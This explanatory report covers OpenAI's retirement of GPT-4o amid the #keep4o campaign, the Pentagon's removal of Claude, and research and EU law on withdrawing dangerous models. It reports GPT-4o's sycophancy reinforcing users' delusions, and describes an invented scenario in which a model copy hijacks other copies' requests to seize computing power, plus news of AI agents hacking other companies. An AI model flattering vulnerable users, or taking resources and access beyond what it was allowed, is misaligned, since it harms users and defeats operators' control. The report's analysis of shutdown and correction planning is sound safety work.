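| Personal support and a history of working together | 11.4% |

Emotional ties were the most common reason, but nearly two thirds of the posts that gave a reason didn't mention them. Of the posts that mentioned a shared history or help with work, study or daily life, 63% also mentioned trust or a relationship. Someone who had written a novel with GPT-4o, for example, might have seen it as both a tool and a companion.

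Wu classified demands separately and found them in 27,560 posts. In 46% of these, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and in 42% they wanted access to GPT-4o kept or restored. In about 21%, they objected to changes in how the model behaved while it was still available. Users asked for a fairer transition, such as longer notice or a better replacement, in only 12%, and for compensation in just over 1%. Only 2.3% of all classified posts were mainly about alternatives. Longer notice would have met few of these demands, because most campaigners were not asking for help in moving to another model.

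These percentages describe campaigners, as Wu acknowledges, and cannot show what GPT-4o users in general thought. People who moved to GPT-5 without complaint had no reason to use the hashtag. The percentages are also based on posts rather than accounts, and each account wrote almost ten posts on average, so a few very active people could have shifted the results.

The classification needs more checking too. Wu has so far tested only the reasons, comparing one person's labels on 200 posts with the majority label from five AI models. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, the scores for the six reasons in the table ranged from 0.52 to 0.80. This agreement is good enough to show that campaigners had several kinds of reason, but the order of the middle four could easily change. The classification will be hard to repeat exactly once OpenAI retires GPT-4o mini.

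An earlier study by Lai analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the first removal and also found both practical dependence and attachment. This agreement makes the finding more credible, though both studies sampled people who were protesting.

### Why OpenAI wanted it gone

OpenAI had doubts about GPT-4o before it first removed the model. In a statement from about the start of August 2025, quoted by Willison, the company said GPT-4o had sometimes "[fallen] short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Restoring the pre-April version had not fully solved the problem. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o still had the highest sycophancy score of any OpenAI model when the company removed it from ChatGPT.

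A sycophantic model is dangerous mainly to people who are already in trouble. A friend might question someone's belief that strangers are following them, while a model that tends to agree may give them more reasons to believe it. Platformer describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of 96,000 ChatGPT conversations posted online by users. It found dozens in which the chatbot made delusional claims to users who seemed to believe them. People choose which conversations to post, and the oldest conversations predated GPT-4o, so the analysis shows that such cases occurred but not how common they were with this model.

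The parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his suicide. On 6 November two legal groups filed seven more suits in California on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The suits alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o early despite internal warnings that it was too sycophantic and psychologically manipulative, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, a Japanese record of the cases. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them. A court would have to decide whether the model caused any of the deaths. After OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more suits against the company in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old, though these may concern other models.

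OpenAI also limited GPT-4o while users could still select it. On 27 September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected. For people who used GPT-4o for emotional support, this was a partial withdrawal, because another model might answer when the conversation became personal.

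In November an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and said he hoped it would die soon. He later apologised for the wording but stood by his reasoning. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, he believed OpenAI had trained the model to please people so effectively that they fought to keep it, and that their campaign was a sign of the problem.

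This argument has some merit, because training on users' approval favours whatever users are reluctant to lose. But people also campaign for products that are good for them, so a campaign alone doesn't show that a model is harmful. Campaigners resented being treated as patients. In Wu's study, 13% of posts that made a demand objected to campaigners being described as addicted, deluded or fake. The lawsuits and the sycophancy scores are better evidence against the model than its popularity is.

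### The second removal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had given no notice in August, but fifteen days still fell well short of the "plenty of notice" that Altman had promised. As with Windows, organisations got more time than individuals. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

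OpenAI (2026) gave two main reasons in the announcement: newer models now had the warmth and creative abilities that people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners disputed the second reason in a February petition, pointing out that free users could not choose the model and that ChatGPT kept switching everyone else to GPT-5. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a reprint from the Wall Street Journal, adds that paying users had to select GPT-4o from a submenu for every new chat.

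The figure may well be accurate, but it partly reflects how difficult OpenAI had made the model to use. If one user in 20 paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. To Vima estimates that 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of people. Even if the total was only 200,000, the accounts in Wu's study would amount to about 3% of it.

The announcement did not mention safety, but people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI officials had found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and wanted to move users to safer models. Although the sources are anonymous, their account fits the company's decision to reroute emotional conversations. OpenAI was also defending lawsuits over GPT-4o, so it had reason not to say publicly that the model was too dangerous to keep. But safety was probably not the only consideration, since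 OpenAI let business customers keep the model for seven more weeks and continued to sell it through the API.

Campaigners replied that the successors did not replace GPT-4o. They found GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 colder, which was part of the reason for their revolt (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI had offered settings for warmth and enthusiasm, and styles such as "Friendly". Better average performance does little for users who valued the way the old model spoke. Wu argues that a technically better version may not replace what the old one was worth to a particular user.

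This objection is right about the loss, but OpenAI could not fully address it without bringing back some of the risk. GPT-4o's flaw was harder to remove than a security flaw because the warmth that comforted some users may have come partly from the same tendency to agree that encouraged other users' delusions. OpenAI could make a successor friendlier, but some users would still miss the behaviour it was trying to remove.

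### What is left of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the API more slowly and in stages. On 17 February 2026, four days after the ChatGPT removal, it shut down the API version that matched the one in ChatGPT, after giving 91 days' notice. Wu found that OpenAI never released a fixed copy of the later ChatGPT version. Anyone who used the API afterwards to keep talking to GPT-4o got a model from 2024, which may not have sounded like the one they remembered.

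OpenAI retired the original version in the October 2026 shutdown. The last two versions, from August and November 2024, were still available in early December and are due to be retired on 14 January 2027, eleven months after GPT-4o left ChatGPT. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that Luna is cheaper but reasons before answering by default, which can slow it down and break older programs. A few transcription models with GPT-4o in their names will stay available until 26 February.

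The campaign has continued with smaller demands. Its main petition had 23,930 signatures by 11 October 2026. In July a coalition led by an Austrian digital rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least promise not to delete them. 量子位 reports that OpenAI has not replied. The coalition argues that release would be safe because OpenAI rated GPT-4o a low risk for cyberattacks, biological weapons and acting autonomously. But those ratings do not cover emotional reliance, the harm at issue in the lawsuits, and OpenAI could not take the weights back after releasing them.

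A company can preserve a model without releasing its weights. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Opus in January 2026 but still lets paying users talk to it. This satisfies people who are attached to the model while letting Anthropic shut it off if it proves harmful.

### Why OpenAI did not give way again

#keep4o drew more posts around the February removal than in August, yet OpenAI reversed only the August removal. Wu's count probably understates the August protest, because the hashtag was new and many people complained on Reddit. Even so, a large and well-organised campaign failed in February, so the number of complaints cannot fully explain why OpenAI reversed one removal and not the other.

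OpenAI was in a much stronger position by then. In August it had replaced everyone's default model at once with one that was partly broken. Over the next six months it kept GPT-5 and its successors as the default, so most people got used to them. It also used the complaints to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more like GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Model release notes* record another change to GPT-5.2's style on 10 February, three days before the removal. Those who still wanted the old model were a small group, and OpenAI could risk losing some of them.

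The protesters therefore won a 190-day delay, for paying users only, and a successor somewhat closer to what they had lost. The delay also had a downside, because for those six months OpenAI sold access to a model that, by the company's own account, sometimes failed to recognise when a user was delusional or emotionally dependent.

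## Removing Claude from the Pentagon

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT over users' objections, but at the Pentagon in 2026 the customer ordered the removal and the provider, Anthropic, wanted to stay. On 27 February President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the military six months to phase out Claude, the company's family of models. Until then, Claude had been the only large language model (an AI model that reads and writes text) publicly known to run on US classified networks. Seven months later the Pentagon had completely stopped using it, according to a BBC report relayed in Ferreira's *Pentágono corta com a Anthropic* (2026).

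### The only model on classified networks

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that in late 2024 Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. Its partner, the defence software company Palantir, hosted Claude inside secure military networks. Palantir also runs the Maven Smart System, which analyses intelligence and helps the military choose targets. Futurism's *Killer Claude* repeats a Washington Post report that Maven had included Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract.

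Many people in the federal government considered Claude more capable than its rivals. In *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, acknowledged that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded". He also said other AI companies had been less aggressive in pursuing large customers by sending engineers to work with them.

### The dispute over terms

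Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept two prohibitions. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of a later court opinion, lists them as "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts.

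That month US forces raided Venezuela and captured its leader, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic then asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid. Anthropic has described the question as routine, but the Pentagon and Palantir took it as a possible threat to their access to Claude. Michael worried that the software might go down or refuse a request during the next such operation. He told Hegseth, and the leadership had a "whoa moment" when they realised how much they depended on one supplier.

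The Pentagon argued that a company restricting lawful uses of a critical tool was inserting itself into the chain of command and putting troops at risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

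Trump's order came about an hour before the deadline. Shortly after the deadline passed, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with the company, in a post quoted in Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). On 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days, which meant by 2 September.

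Neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic wanted Claude shut off immediately. Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to transfer its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026). Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat operations. The Pentagon could therefore keep using Claude while it prepared a replacement, and could compare the two.

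### What the Pentagon had to replace

Replacing the model itself was the easy part. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", a job the magazine says takes minutes. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, explained that Claude sat on top of existing software and worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. A program that sends text to one model and shows the answer to an analyst can send the same text to another model.

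Removing everything that staff and contractors had built around Claude took much longer. Technicians had to disconnect Claude from one piece of software after another, and any replacement had to pass security reviews before it could run on a classified network. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office took months. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaced an existing one. Air Force Times carried the Reuters report in March.

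Maven also needed some rebuilding. Two people familiar with the system told Reuters that it used prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One step in a workflow might have the model list the vehicles mentioned in a batch of reports, and the next might put them on a map. A new model that formats the list differently may break the second step. Worse, it may miss a vehicle without causing an error. Somebody has to test each step, as ordinary developers should when a provider retires a model. Palantir had good reason to do this quickly, because its Maven-related contracts could be worth more than $1 billion.

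Users also had to change their habits. People who had worked with Claude for months knew which prompts it handled badly and which answers to check. Kahn studies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines, and feared a slightly higher risk of it early in the transition. People would still be looking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. The most skilled users had the most to relearn because they had built the most elaborate workflows.

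Kahn's description of a chatbot does not entirely fit the Reuters account, in which developers feared losing agents they had created to search vast amounts of data. Kahn was describing classified networks, where the Pentagon tightly controlled what Claude could do, and some of those developers may have worked elsewhere. A chatbot that only answers questions can be replaced fairly quickly, but the timetable is longer if its answers feed into other programs, because those programs have to be checked too.

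### Resistance and the war in Iran

Many of the people who had to carry out the order disliked it. One IT contractor told Reuters that career staff hated it because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor thought Claude was the best model and said Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. An official said staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it. In some cases, staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand with tools such as Microsoft Excel.

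Some staff, however, were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still using Claude to create workflows, which would leave more to replace later. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another model or remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. Waiting made sense for anyone who expected the government to change its mind, as it did for Windows 10 users who had already seen Microsoft move a deadline.

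Reuters' sources were mostly anonymous, and people who liked Claude had the most reason to complain to a reporter, so we can't tell from their accounts how common the resistance was. But Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer and an official responsible for the transition, also expected it to be slow. On 17 March he said it would take more than a month just to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

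The United States attacked Iran on the weekend after Trump's order. CBS News' *Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military* cites two sources confirming that the military used Claude for the attack and was still using it days later. Capital Brief repeats a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, was helping to identify and rank targets in real time. Michael described more mundane uses to CBS News, such as summarising documents and making supply chains more efficient.

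The military was not defying Trump by continuing to use Claude, although CBS News described this as use "despite a government-wide ban". Trump had told agencies to stop immediately, but he had also allowed six months for the phase-out. The military's choice to keep Claude during a war still shows how useful commanders found it. Some defence technology companies dropped Claude within days, but they were not fighting a war and risked losing a lot of military business.

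### Past the deadline

The Pentagon found other suppliers quickly. OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and by 7 March the Pentagon had also brought in xAI and was trying to add Google. Getting their models into use took longer. On 8 June, more than three months after the order, Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was still testing models from all three companies.

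On 31 August, officials announced that Grok and ChatGPT had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The portal is for unclassified work, so the announcement was not evidence that the classified systems had moved.

Michael gave the first public figure on 10 September, eight days after the deadline. "I'd say about 90% has transitioned," he told reporters (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He added that Maven and Palantir's other work had moved "months ago" and that the Pentagon would finish by the end of the month. He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or amount of work. The remaining tenth may have included some of the hardest cases.

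The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. iNews24, a Korean news site that summarised the BBC report, adds that the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was in several systems. It puts the delay at about two months, but the BBC report came only five weeks after the end of August, so the delay must have been shorter. The removal took at most 220 days from Trump's order, or just over seven months.

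It is less certain how long Maven took to move, because Michael gave no exact date. He was in a position to know that the move had happened months earlier, but he had also led the negotiations with Anthropic and had reason to make the transition sound smooth. Outsiders cannot check his account because the systems are classified. The Pentagon missed its overall deadline regardless of when Maven moved.

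Seven months was still fast for the Pentagon. The US Navy was paying for Windows XP patches 14 months after Microsoft ended support. The removal also took much less time than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders thought certification alone could take. Senior officials probably hurried the security reviews, though none has said so. Another estimate, which CBS News attributes to Defense One's sources, was closer but vague, at three months or longer.

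It is harder to judge whether the replacements were as good. Michael said that Maven users who had seen newer versions of ChatGPT liked them "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok faster than both. But they were comparing new models with one that the Pentagon was phasing out, so their preference may reflect six months of progress in AI as much as any difference between the companies. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home was enough to do what took four hours on government systems. That isn't a fair test of the models either, because the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which offered no API access and no way to build agents.

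The Pentagon could remove Claude because its leaders were determined and other companies sold capable models. Staff who stalled could delay the order but not stop it, because the leadership kept to its decision for seven months. Without substitutes, the order would have left more people working in Excel during a war, and the leadership would have found it much harder to insist on it.

### The two court cases

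Anthropic challenged the supply-chain designation in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws. In the first case, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled for the company on 27 August, six months after Trump's order. *Understand Anthropic vs. Department of War* (CDR Salamander, 2026) quotes CNN's report that Lin found that the government's actions were unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic the process required by the Fifth Amendment.

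*The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lin's ruling permanently blocked the wider campaign against Anthropic, including the orders to other agencies and the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company, but left the military free to choose another supplier. Anyone who had delayed replacing Claude in the hope that a court would require the Pentagon to keep it had therefore misjudged what Anthropic could win.

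The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which voted two to one on 25 September to uphold Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under a 2018 law on procurement security. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business.

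On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 21 October Vincent reported that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors".

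Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that the full court would probably agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. Even if Anthropic wins, the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude again, and it would now have to pay for a second migration to restore Claude.

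### Relying on one model

Michael told reporters in September that it had been a mistake for the Pentagon to be "solely reliant on one model", whether or not it had a dispute with Anthropic. He pointed out that the model might have fallen behind its competitors and left troops with a worse tool. In March he had said he wanted all the major companies on the same terms because he needed redundancy.

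He was right about the mistake, and a senior official made much the same point to Reuters about developers who relied on Claude Code. With several approved models on a classified network, the Pentagon would not have to start security reviews after losing one. But approval is only part of the work of switching. If Maven's developers write their workflows for ChatGPT and another team writes its own for Grok, each will still depend on a single model. In Kim's study, even projects already set up to call several models usually migrated late. To benefit from redundancy, the Pentagon would have to run important workflows on a second model regularly and fix what fails.

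Having several suppliers also does little to protect a buyer from a restriction that they all impose. OpenAI at first accepted the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use, but after a backlash from the public and its own staff, it added limits on surveillance that Anthropic had also wanted.

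## Withdrawing a dangerous AI model that many depend on

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Claude and could keep using it in the meantime. A provider that discovers a dangerous flaw in its own model may have only hours to withdraw it, and most of its customers may want to keep using it.

Suppose a provider learns, three months after release, that a simple trick makes its model give accurate instructions for producing a dangerous virus. By then a hospital group uses the model to summarise patients' notes, a bank uses it to check payments for fraud, and a software company has built it into a product that thousands of other firms have bought. The provider hosts the model, so it can stop answering requests within minutes. Hospital staff would then have to read the notes themselves. The bank would have to hold payments or let them through unchecked. The software company's customers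 would lose a tool, perhaps without knowing whose model it ran on.

### Why a provider might hesitate

*Deployment corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines what a developer could do in this position. They warn that a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries. The provider would lose income while the model was off, and customers whose applications broke might switch to a competitor for good. The provider might also owe those customers money if its contracts guaranteed a minimum uptime with no exception for emergencies.

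A cautious company may have to bear these losses alone while its rivals keep operating. If the trick also works on a rival's model, people who want to misuse the technology can switch to that model, and the shutdown achieves little. The company may also expect open-weight models to catch up soon, which would make any benefit temporary.

The harm from a shutdown is easier to see than the benefit. A shutdown immediately harms customers whom the provider can name, while the people it protects are strangers who might never have been harmed anyway. A manager who prevents a disaster by shutting down the model may never be able to prove it.

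Companies have withdrawn AI models quickly when little depended on them. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline after 16 hours because of its offensive posts, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made up scientific facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither had been available long enough for many people to build on it. They expect companies to be less willing to act as dependence grows.

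### Five kinds of correction

O'Brien and colleagues use "deployment corrections" to mean restrictions a developer can place on a model after release. They sort these into five kinds, which the developer can combine. The last column of the table adds the likely effect on an ordinary business customer.

| Kind of correction | Examples | Likely effect on a customer |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Block suspicious accounts, or serve only an approved list | None, unless the customer loses access |
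| Limiting frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Busy applications slow down or stop |
| Restricting capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, shorten the text the model can consider | Some tasks fail |
| Restricting uses | Ban high-stakes applications, stop the model from browsing the web | Some products have to close |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from sale, cut its power, delete it | Every request fails |

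If a model gave out instructions for making a virus, its provider might start by filtering answers about biology. The filter would hardly affect a bank, but it could hinder a hospital's research laboratory. If people found ways around the filter, the provider could limit the model to approved customers, and then shut it down.

The paper divides the response into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Most of the difficult decisions belong in preparation, when the company lists the dangers it can foresee, chooses the evidence that will trigger a response and decides who may order one. In one example, the company holds an emergency meeting because of evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. It then keeps the model running only for safety-critical customers and moves everyone else to an older model until it has fixed the problem.

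Monitoring means testing the released model regularly and watching how people use it. During execution, the company restricts the model, alerts the authorities and helps essential customers switch to a backup. Recovery includes repairs, outside testing, compensation and deciding whether to bring the model back.

Staff need the authority to act because a flaw can do a lot of damage while they look for somebody senior. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. An AI company could similarly let its overnight security team shut down a model. It would also need to protect staff who did this in good faith but turned out to be wrong, because otherwise they would probably wait for the chief executive.

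The provider and its essential customers would agree on fallbacks in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or people doing the work by hand. Contracts would require customers to maintain a fallback and would allow the provider to restrict the model in an emergency. They would also exclude such emergencies from any uptime guarantee, so that the provider isn't under pressure to restore a dangerous model. The paper acknowledges that customers might still neglect their fallbacks. It also suggests that AI companies could share the losses from a shutdown through a mutual fund, as shipowners do for large claims.

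This plan is only a proposal, and its examples are invented. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) still listed deployment corrections among the technical problems researchers had to solve.

### Exempting essential users

One of the invented cases shows what can go wrong when a provider exempts its most important customers. A company has released a model with internet access, and people have been using it for a week. Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15% of its answers have nothing to do with the question, and over the next hour the share rises to about 30%.

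The company has set the model to shut down automatically for everyone except a short list of essential users if users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. But only about one in ten wrong answers reaches a person who can mark it, because the rest go straight into other programs. When 15% of answers are wrong, users can therefore mark at most 1.5% of all answers. If the 3% limit applies to all answers, the shutdown cannot happen until 30% of answers are wrong, at around 3 a.m.

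The essential users keep their access, and about 15% of the answers they receive are still wrong. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out that somebody or something is replacing customers' requests with questions about biology. The team leader shuts the model down completely without waking the chief executive.

Suppose one of the exempted customers is a hospital group that sends 2,000 requests an hour. From 3 to 5 a.m. it would receive about 600 wrong answers. If its use resembles everyone else's, about 540 would go into other programs without anyone reading them. A doctor would notice a paragraph about proteins in place of a patient's history, but a program that searches the paragraph for allergies would find none and might record that the patient has none.

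The company later discovers that the model itself caused the problem. A user had asked one running copy to develop a drug against all viruses. The copy decided it needed more computing power and took it by hijacking requests meant for other copies. Because the company had exempted the essential users, the model could keep hijacking requests for two more hours. The exemption also let the model read and replace messages from the customers whose data was most sensitive.

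In another of the paper's cases, an exemption makes more sense. Criminals and political groups are using a model to run large numbers of automated agents, so the AI company caps prompts per hour for everyone except essential services. An electricity company that uses the model for one narrow task isn't contributing to the misuse, and cutting its access would protect nobody. In the remaining case, the AI company considers an exemption but rejects it, because attackers skilled enough to get around its filters could also break into the exempted accounts.

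Exempting essential users from a withdrawal therefore works best when the danger is misuse by people the provider can keep out. It works poorly when the model itself is faulty, because wrong answers do the most harm to essential users. The provider may not know at first which problem it has. Moving essential users to a different system until the cause is clear would be safer, but this requires a fallback that already works.

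### Repairing the model instead

A provider can often repair a hosted model without taking it offline. A repair on the provider's servers reaches every customer at once, whereas Microsoft had to wait for owners of Windows XP to install its patches. When OpenAI rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, customers did not have to do anything.

It is harder to know whether such a repair has worked. Unlike ordinary software, an AI model has no faulty line of code for a patch to correct. Developers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that one common training method steers a model away from dangerous answers without removing the underlying ability. Someone may still find a way to use that ability. OpenAI's rollback also only partly solved the problem with GPT-4o.

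Repairs can also break customers' applications. If the provider reduces how much text the model can consider, programs that send long documents will fail. Subtler changes may make answers worse without producing an error.

Withdrawing the model is more certain to stop the danger, as long as the provider controls every copy. Restoring an older version keeps most applications running, but it may have the same flaw. In the hijacking case, the company refuses to bring back earlier models until it has tested them for the same behaviour. A sensible provider would restrict a dangerous model before repairing it, because it can't know how long the repair will take. It has more reason to keep the model running during the repair if the flaw is mild or a shutdown would itself endanger people.

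### What providers have adopted

Providers already use several of these corrections, though some only for ordinary retirements. OpenAI can shorten its notice periods for safety reasons, and it restricted one use of GPT-4o without withdrawing the model by rerouting sensitive conversations. Google closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new customers. Anthropic could restore a retired model from its saved weights if a replacement turned out to be dangerous.

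AI companies have done less about fallbacks, at least in public. OpenAI recommends a replacement when it retires a model but leaves customers to test it. Hospitals and banks may have negotiated better fallback terms in private contracts. For everyone else, an emergency shutdown would probably resemble a retirement without the notice period, and many developers switch models late even with months of notice.

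Most providers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* summarises the code's safety chapter as covering risk assessment, safeguards and incident reporting. These measures belong mainly to the preparation and monitoring stages.

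A company that signs a code may still not report a problem to the authorities through the proper channel. In Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on a security incident known as RubyGems, though the Commission knew about it and was in contact with the company. EU law requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it is somewhat unclear how serious an incident must be.

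### The European power to recall a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission "may request" that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict its supply, withdraw it or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. The Commission's power over them took effect on 2 August 2026.

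A provider that intentionally or negligently ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. If a model's European sales made up 10% of the provider's turnover, a 3% fine would equal about three and a half months of those sales, so the provider might lose less by paying it than by withdrawing the model for a year. It would still risk further penalties, and lawsuits from anyone the model went on to harm.

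The Act does not specify exactly what withdrawing or recalling a model means. Its definitions, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, cover AI systems, such as a finished chatbot. Withdrawing a system means preventing its further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that use it, taking it out of service or disabling it. If the same distinction applies to models, a withdrawal might stop new sales without affecting the hospital's access, and only a recall would clearly end that access. The distinction is less clear for a hosted model, because the provider supplies it again with every answer.

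Under Article 93, the Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models) only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The article doesn't set this condition for withdrawing or recalling a model, though a court would probably expect comparable evidence.

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, consults a board of national representatives before evaluating a model. It can then demand access to the model and its source code and bring in independent experts. The office may also hold talks with the provider before requesting any measure. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the provider's promises binding and close the matter. The provider can then repair the model instead of withdrawing it, but the process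 suits a danger that develops over months.

A newer rule lets the European Commission act faster. Article 5 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted on 20 July 2026, allows it to order urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. The Commission needs only initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act and doesn't have to open formal proceedings first.

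This is the closest thing in EU law to an emergency stop for AI models, but the order must be based on a breach, and a model can turn out to be dangerous even though its provider has met every obligation. A provider might also challenge the rule in court. The Commission adopted it under provisions on carrying out evaluations and imposing fines, and a judge would have to decide whether these allow the Commission to take a model off the market.

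The Commission began using its new powers within weeks, starting with the milder ones. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, asked by a journalist about recent incidents with OpenAI's agents, the spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents had hacked other companies, according to a news report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents.

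The threat of a recall may persuade a provider to repair its model, so the power could be useful even if the Commission never exercises it. The power is less likely to help in the first hours of an emergency. The Commission calls technical talks with providers its first tool of choice, and its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. A team that small would have to rely on the provider for most of its information. A recall would also cover only the EU, so a provider could comply by blocking European users, as OpenAI did in Italy in 2023, and keep the model running elsewhere.

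### California's shutdown clause and Europe's exit plans

California came close to requiring developers to be able to shut down their largest models. Senate Bill 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to build in the ability to carry out a full shutdown promptly and describe when it would use it.

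The bill would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure such as power or water supplies. It did not forbid disruptive shutdowns or set a limit on how much disruption was acceptable. This flexibility was useful to developers, but a reluctant company could also have used it as an excuse to wait.

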